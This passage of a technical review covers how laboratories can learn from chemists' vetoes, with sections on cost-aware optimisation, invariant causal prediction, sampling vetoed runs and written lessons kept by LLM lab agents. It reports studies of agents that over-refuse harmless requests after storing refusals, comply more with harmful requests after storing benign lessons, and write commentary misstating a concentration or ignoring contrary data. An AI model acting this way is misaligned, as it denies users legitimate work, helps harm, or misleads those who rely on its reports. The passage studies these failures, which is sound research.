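The savings depend heavily on whether a cheap reagent works. With phenethylamine, the search needed only an inexpensive base. With morpholine, the best ligand was also the most expensive, so a strict price veto would have made that campaign fail. The savings are also measured against a search that bought every available reagent almost immediately, which few chemists would do.

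They suggest that the cost could also represent waiting time, environmental impact or safety. Waiting time fits well, since a good enough result can justify it. Safety does not fit, because a subtracted penalty would allow a dangerous run whenever the expected yield was high enough. The penalty for a purchase also disappears after the first use, whereas a reaction that could burst the vessel is just as dangerous the second time.

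Some price vetoes depend on the stage of the campaign. A chemist who has reached a yield of 95% may refuse to buy a $200 ligand that she would have accepted when the best yield was 40%, because she has decided that the search has gone far enough. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* notes that stopping rules that ignore the cost of experiments cannot guarantee that unnecessary experiments will be avoided when costs are high. A veto model whose inputs don't include the best yield at the time will treat the late refusal as an objection to the ligand itself.

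### Testing which relationships hold across campaigns

A laboratory with several old campaigns can look for features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same in all of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical test. If a set of features contains all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome should depend on them in the same way in every campaign, even when other things change. Their procedure has three steps:

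1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the outcome depends on those features in the same way in all campaigns, and discard the set if it does not.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every surviving set.

If the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the procedure keeps is a real cause.

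In the first version of the ligand example, the ligand is expensive in campaign 1, and the chemist vetoes 64 of 200 proposals. Campaign 2 has the same mix of proposals, but the ligand is cheap, and the same chemist vetoes only the 40 hot ones. The recorded features of each proposal are temperature, ligand and price.

| Features in the set | Proposals compared | Veto rate, campaign 1 | Veto rate, campaign 2 | Survives? |
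|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 32% | 20% | No |
| Temperature | Cold | 15% | 0% | No |
| Ligand | With this ligand | 80% | 20% | No |
| Temperature and ligand | Cold, with this ligand | 75% | 0% | No |
| Price | Cheap | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Temperature and price | Cold and cheap | 0% | 0% | Yes |

The larger sets that include price also survive. Price is the only feature in all the surviving sets, so the procedure correctly identifies price, not the ligand itself, as a factor in the vetoes.

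But it does not identify temperature, because the share of hot proposals was the same in both campaigns. A third campaign would fix this if half of its 200 proposals were hot and all its ligands were cheap. The veto rate for cheap proposals would then be 50% instead of 20%. This would rule out price alone, and every remaining set would include both temperature and price.

The guarantee therefore protects against naming a false cause, but missing a real cause is more dangerous in a laboratory. A team that kept only the features identified from the first two campaigns would permit every hot run. The test helps decide which learned restrictions to question, but a feature's absence from the result is no evidence that the team can safely ignore it.

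The procedure identifies nothing from a single campaign, which agrees with the tie between "hot" and "costly". Peters and colleagues also show that merging campaigns can be a mistake, because the merged data give each test more power but hide the differences that separate one explanation from another. An archive should therefore keep campaign labels. A long campaign can also be split, for example by date, which might help if the price changed halfway through.

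The method assumes that nothing changes the outcome except through the recorded features. If the laboratory does not record prices, the price cut breaks this assumption by changing the chemist's rule directly. The method can then test only the first four sets in the table, and all of them fail. From this the team can at least tell that its records are missing something important. A new chemist or a revised safety rule would cause the same problem. Testing the outcomes of completed runs instead of vetoes avoids some of this, because a ligand's price does not affect the reaction, but the runs are still a selected sample.

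Peters and colleagues mostly assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the features and the outcome. Their main results cover linear relationships, but they suggest a simpler test for yes-or-no outcomes that compares average prediction errors between campaigns. The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give about a million sets. With few experiments, the tests will miss the differences that would rule out many false explanations.

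### Running a sample of the vetoed experiments

The remaining remedy is to run some of the rejected experiments. A second chemist, who does not know why the first rejected them, reviews all 64 for safety. In the example, this reviewer would exclude the 40 hot experiments and pass the 24 cold ones. The laboratory then picks 8 of the 24 at random and runs them.

Suppose 6 of the 8 sampled runs succeed. Each represents three vetoed runs, so about 18 of the 24 would have worked. Adding the 7 successes among the 8 runs that the first chemist allowed gives an estimated success rate of 25 in 32, or 78%, for cold runs with the ligand. Without the sample, the rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 97%. A sample of eight still leaves a wide margin, roughly from 50% to 95%, but it is enough to reject the idea that these experiments rarely work.

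Running even a small sample of the vetoed experiments has a good chance of exposing a mistaken prohibition. If a quarter of them would succeed, 8 chosen at random will include at least one success about 90% of the time. The selection has to be random because a chemist who picks the most promising candidates will overestimate how many of the others would have worked.

The random selection need not be uniform. When Jia and colleagues generated their random crystal-growing reactions, they made settings near the published recipe more likely than settings near the limits. A laboratory can also make some vetoed experiments more likely to be selected than others, as long as every experiment that passed the review has some chance of selection and the software records that chance. The analysis then weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection.

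Eight runs take time and reagents, and in this example they also require the expensive ligand that the chemist was trying not to buy. It may be sensible to wait until the price falls or to borrow a small amount from another laboratory.

The second chemist can also make mistakes. If they miss 2% of hazards, an average of 0.8 of the 40 hot experiments will pass review, and the laboratory, which samples one in three, will run about 0.27 of them. The chance of a dangerous run is then roughly one in four, which is far too high. Another reviewer with the same error rate would reduce it to about 1 in 190 if the two made mistakes independently, but chemists with similar training may overlook the same hazard. Fixed limits on temperature, pressure and quantity should therefore exclude the obvious dangers before anyone reviews the list.

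Sampling is most useful for vetoes whose reason is missing or amounts to "this won't work". For a price veto, a successful run shows that the experiment works, which the chemist may never have doubted, while the price itself can be checked for free against a current price list. The hot experiments are excluded from the sample, so evidence about them has to come from dedicated hazard tests, like the sealed-cell tests in the T2 investigation.

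## Written lessons kept by laboratory AI agents

A laboratory can also store a constraint as a written sentence. Some automated laboratories plan with an agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and sends commands to the equipment. After a run, the agent can write down what went wrong. Before a later run, the software searches these notes and copies the relevant ones into the model's prompt. Because this changes the notes and not the model, people can read, edit or delete a lesson.

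### One veto as a sentence and as a boundary

Suppose the record of a campaign contains the entry "rejected: peroxide above 60 °C in a sealed vial". Hydrogen peroxide gives off oxygen as it decomposes, and the gas could burst a closed vial. Every proposal in that campaign used peroxide in sealed vials, so a classifier fitted to the chemist's decisions could learn only from temperature. Suppose it learned

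$$P(\text{reject}\mid T) = S\left(\frac{T-60}{2}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature in °C and $S$ is the usual S-shaped curve.

| Proposal | Classifier's probability of rejection | The sentence, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Peroxide, sealed vial, 58 °C | 0.27 | Allowed |
| Peroxide, sealed vial, 61 °C | 0.62 | Rejected |
| Peroxide, sealed vial, 90 °C | More than 0.99 | Rejected |
| Peroxide, open flask, 65 °C | 0.92 | Not covered |
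| No peroxide, sealed vial, 65 °C | 0.92 | Not covered |

The sentence is more useful than the classifier for the open flask. The words "in a sealed vial" record the condition and suggest the reason, so an agent that knows some chemistry can infer that pressure is no longer the problem. The classifier cannot make that inference, and adding a column for vessel type would not help, because the vessel never varied in its data.

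However, a case the sentence does not cover may still be unsafe. Hot peroxide can also start a fire in an open flask, and the chemist may never have considered open flasks. An agent that treats everything the sentence leaves out as permitted could make a dangerous mistake. A longer entry, such as "gas could burst the vial; open vessels not assessed", would make this less likely.

The classifier is more useful than the sentence near the limit, where it separates a borderline proposal from an extreme one. The sentence doesn't make that distinction or show whether the chemist rejected one proposal or fifty. A language model will produce a percentage if asked, but that figure is calibrated only if, for example, chemists reject about 90% of the proposals it rates as 90% likely to be rejected. Checking this requires recorded decisions, which a laboratory that kept only sentences would not have.

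### How LabEvolver stores and retrieves lessons

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, tested written lessons on a robot arm that prepares solutions. The system keeps three kinds:

- **Skill lessons** record control settings that worked, such as how early to stop pouring.
- **Strategy lessons** record useful procedures. For a target of pH 5, one might be that a solution starting at pH 7.74 needs about 8 g of acid before the next measurement.
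- **Safety lessons** record actions that the software blocked, the diagnosed cause and a way to avoid the problem.

The blocks come from an automatic safety gate. Before each action, it checks that the command is well formed, fits the progress of the experiment and is physically possible. For example, the gate stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube. The gate logs each violation so that the agent can plan again.

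None of the lessons came from a human veto. When software blocks an action, nobody sees what would have happened, just as with a veto, but the rule it applied is always known. Chemists' rejections would be harder to learn from because the reasons are missing and the standards change.

A lesson goes through four steps:

1. After a trial, the software turns the record into lessons and links each one to the state of the laboratory in which it was useful.
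2. It compares them with the stored lessons. It adds new ones, merges duplicates, and raises or lowers the scores of existing ones.
3. From time to time, it lowers the scores of lessons that have not contributed to successful trials, and deletes any whose score falls below zero.
4. Before the next trial, it retrieves the lessons that best match the goal and the starting state. It searches again at checkpoints during long tasks.

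Deleting lessons keeps the memory small. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the system held 281 records after 500 tasks, compared with 1,177 for an earlier method called MemP. It also completed 91.4% of the tasks within 20 steps, compared with 87.6% for MemP and 76.2% for ReAct, an agent without a memory.

But this rule suits everyday lessons better than warnings about rare hazards. If a laboratory applied it to the peroxide entry and then used no peroxide for a year, the warning could disappear before anyone needed it. In LabEvolver, losing a safety lesson should mainly waste time, because the gate still blocks the action. But the gate covers only hazards that people have programmed into it, and Wang and colleagues list this reliance on human-designed rules as a limitation.

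### Tests on new liquids and new targets

The main laboratory test was to bring a solution to pH 5. Wang and colleagues compared the full LabEvolver system with a version that had no lessons, with ReAct, and with Act, a simpler agent that chooses actions without reasoning between them. They report one result for each method with each of three language models, and the table combines each method's three results.

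| Method | Reached pH 5 | Mean additions of reagent | Total blocked actions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 of 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 11.2 minutes |
| ReAct | 3 of 3 | 5.7 | 5 | 25.8 minutes |
| LabEvolver without lessons | 3 of 3 | 4.7 | 18 | 25.0 minutes |
| LabEvolver | 3 of 3 | 2.3 | 2 | 13.4 minutes |

The paper's headline figure of 60% fewer blocked actions compares 2 blocked actions with ReAct's 5. The drop from 18 to 2 is a better measure of what the lessons contributed, but 15 of those 18 blocks came from a single language model. Act also had only two blocked actions but never reached the target, so a low count alone does not show that an agent has learned what to avoid. The reductions in time and reagent use are more convincing because they occurred with all three models when lessons were used.

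Other tests changed the task. The robot practised pouring 20 g of water 40 times, then poured water, sugar solution and olive oil in amounts from 10 to 40 g. Of 43 test pours, 41 landed within 0.2 g of the target. The software chose new control settings for each combination of liquid and amount, so it reused a way of tuning the pour and did not need the old settings to stay valid. The figures measure only final accuracy, so they do not show how much practice the lessons from water saved.

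In the closest test to a transfer between campaigns, the agent had to reach a pH of 6 and an electrical conductivity of 300 at the same time. Lessons from pouring and from adjusting only pH already reduced trial and error. Including lessons from earlier tasks that adjusted both, none with the same target, cut the number of additions from 21 to 11 and the time by 55%.

All the laboratory tests used the same arm, gripper, camera, balance and water-quality meter. The comparisons varied the liquids, amounts and targets, so they provide no evidence about whether lessons transfer to different equipment. The software maps the bench from camera images before each trial, which should help it cope with a new layout. However, the lesson about 8 g of acid would be wrong in a laboratory whose acid is twice as concentrated, unless the stored record includes the concentration.

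### Written context in the choice of experiments

LabEvolver's lessons guide how a robot carries out a task. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that text can also influence which experiments an optimiser proposes. The user writes an "experiment card" that describes the aim, the adjustable settings and any constraints. One task was to find the mixture of ten chemicals that produces hydrogen fastest under light. Its card limits the total volume of liquid to 5 mL so that the mixture will "fit inside the vial". Because the card includes the reason, a laboratory with larger vials would know that it can raise the limit.

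The language model reads the card and proposes the first five experiments. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation then takes over until progress stalls, which for ten settings initially means seven steps in a row with little improvement. What happens next depends on the Gaussian process's average uncertainty, compared with the highest uncertainty seen so far:

- Above 50% of that level, the language model proposes new experiments.
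- Between 30% and 50%, it picks two of five candidates from the optimiser.
- Below 30%, the optimiser continues alone.

The software consults the language model less often when the model's suggestions do badly. Suppose the best hydrogen rate so far is 16 µmol per hour and the first suggestion after a stall gives 12. A suggestion that set a new record would score 1, but this one scores $1/(1+e^{4/16})$, or 0.44. Averaging that with the starting trust score of 0.9 lowers the trust score to 0.67, so the software waits for 11 stalled steps instead of 7 before consulting the model again. The trust score depends only on how well the suggestions perform, so a suggestion that succeeds by luck raises it even if the model's explanation is wrong.

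BORA's software checks every suggestion against the constraints rather than relying on the language model to obey the card. It allows three attempts to correct an invalid suggestion, then falls back on the optimiser. This matches the advice of Chen and colleagues, who warn that a language model's unchecked suggestions are prone to subtle violations of feasibility and safety limits. A laboratory that changes its vials therefore has to update both the card's text, which explains the limit, and the check that enforces it.

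Cissé and colleagues tested BORA on six simulated tasks. For the hydrogen task, a model fitted to 1,119 earlier experiments replaced the laboratory. On this task, BORA's total regret was 47% lower than that of ColaBO, which uses one fixed guess about where the optimum lies. BORA also found much better mixtures than the language model alone, which started well but soon stopped improving. However, members of the same research group had published the original hydrogen experiment in 2020, so the language model may have seen the results in its training data. Cissé and colleagues hid the names of the mathematical test functions to prevent such recognition, but the hydrogen card names the chemicals.

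Each BORA campaign starts from its own card, with no memory of earlier campaigns. A user could add lessons from an earlier reaction to the card, but Senthil Vel and colleagues say researchers have not yet explored supplying knowledge from related reactions as text.

BORA's commentary on the hydrogen task shows why such lessons would need checking. After 26 experiments, the language model wrote that the best result used cysteine at 1.50 g/L. The actual setting was 1.5 mL of a stock solution labelled 100 g/L, in a mixture of at most 5 mL, which gives a concentration of at least 30 g/L. The error did no harm during the campaign because the software handles the settings as numbers. But a second laboratory that followed the written comment would use about a twentieth of the right amount.

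In the same commentary, the language model proposed adding SDS, a detergent, because it might disperse the catalyst better. One of the 26 experiments had already used almost the same mixture with twice as much SDS and produced only 0.81 µmol per hour, compared with 12.62 for a similar mixture without SDS. The model had both results in its prompt and still recommended the detergent, with medium confidence. A model can therefore keep a plausible explanation in its written commentary even when data in the same prompt count against it.

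### Whether agents follow their notes

A stored lesson may also have little effect on what an agent does. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by scrambling or replacing agents' memories, which were full records of past attempts in some tests and short written lessons in others. The tasks included web browsing, household simulations and question answering, but no laboratory work.

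The agents usually performed much worse when their full records were damaged but about the same when their short lessons were. In one system that stored only short lessons, removing them lowered performance, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made almost no difference. The agents seemed to benefit from having some text there, whatever its content.

Lessons could also mislead agents. Zhao and colleagues examined web tasks that agents completed without lessons but failed with them. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 30% of these failures came from following outdated assumptions about a page's layout or workflow. A laboratory agent could make the same mistake after someone replaces an instrument.

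LabEvolver's tests compare lessons with no lessons, so they do not rule out that any added text would have helped. The test with pH and conductivity is better evidence that the content mattered, because more relevant lessons helped more. Swapping in lessons from an unrelated task would test this directly.

The kind of lesson in memory can also change how willing an agent is to act. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models lessons from harmless tasks only, then asked them to do harmful ones. All seven complied more often on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a related test, padding the prompt to the same length without any lessons left GPT-4o's rate at 38%, so the content of the lessons caused most of the increase.

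Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused harmless requests. This suggests that a laboratory agent could become too ready to heat a sealed vial if its memory is full of successful runs, and could reject safe experiments if its memory is full of vetoes. The agents were tested on web and household tasks, so the size of either effect in a laboratory is unknown.

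### Keeping a lesson within its conditions

The peroxide entry could easily become too broad. "Peroxide" might mean a dilute solution of hydrogen peroxide or an organic peroxide that chemists routinely heat above 100 °C to start a polymerisation. If the software merges the entry with a similar one about metal cans, the result might be "avoid heating peroxides", which omits the temperature and the vessel. The agent would then reject safe experiments, and if a trial succeeded without those experiments, the lesson's score could rise.

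*PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes robot software that records each failure with the aim, the evidence, the diagnosed cause, the attempted correction and whether later runs confirmed that the correction worked. The software does not assume that a lesson from one robot applies to another unless the lesson's preconditions match. For the peroxide entry, the preconditions would include the compound, its concentration, the type of vial and its pressure rating. A new vial with a higher rating would prompt a review of the old limit.

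Learning from people's corrections is a less developed use of written lessons. *STELLA* (2025), a biomedical agent, builds its library of reasoning templates from successful examples, though experts can give feedback as it works. *MatOS* (2026), an agent system for materials research, comes closer to learning from vetoes. It uses task records and user feedback to decide which methods, tools and checks to revise, then reviews whether each revision is valid and where it applies. But user feedback is broader than vetoes and could include, for example, a request for a clearer graph.

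A laboratory could test a written veto without running any experiments, because the agent only has to judge proposals. The team would give the agent the peroxide entry and proposals above and below 60 °C, in sealed and open vessels, with and without peroxide. The team would then change "60" to "90" in the entry and repeat the test. If the agent's answers at 75 °C in a sealed vial stay the same, it is not using the number in the entry. If it also rejects heating water to 75 °C in an open flask, it is applying the lesson too broadly.
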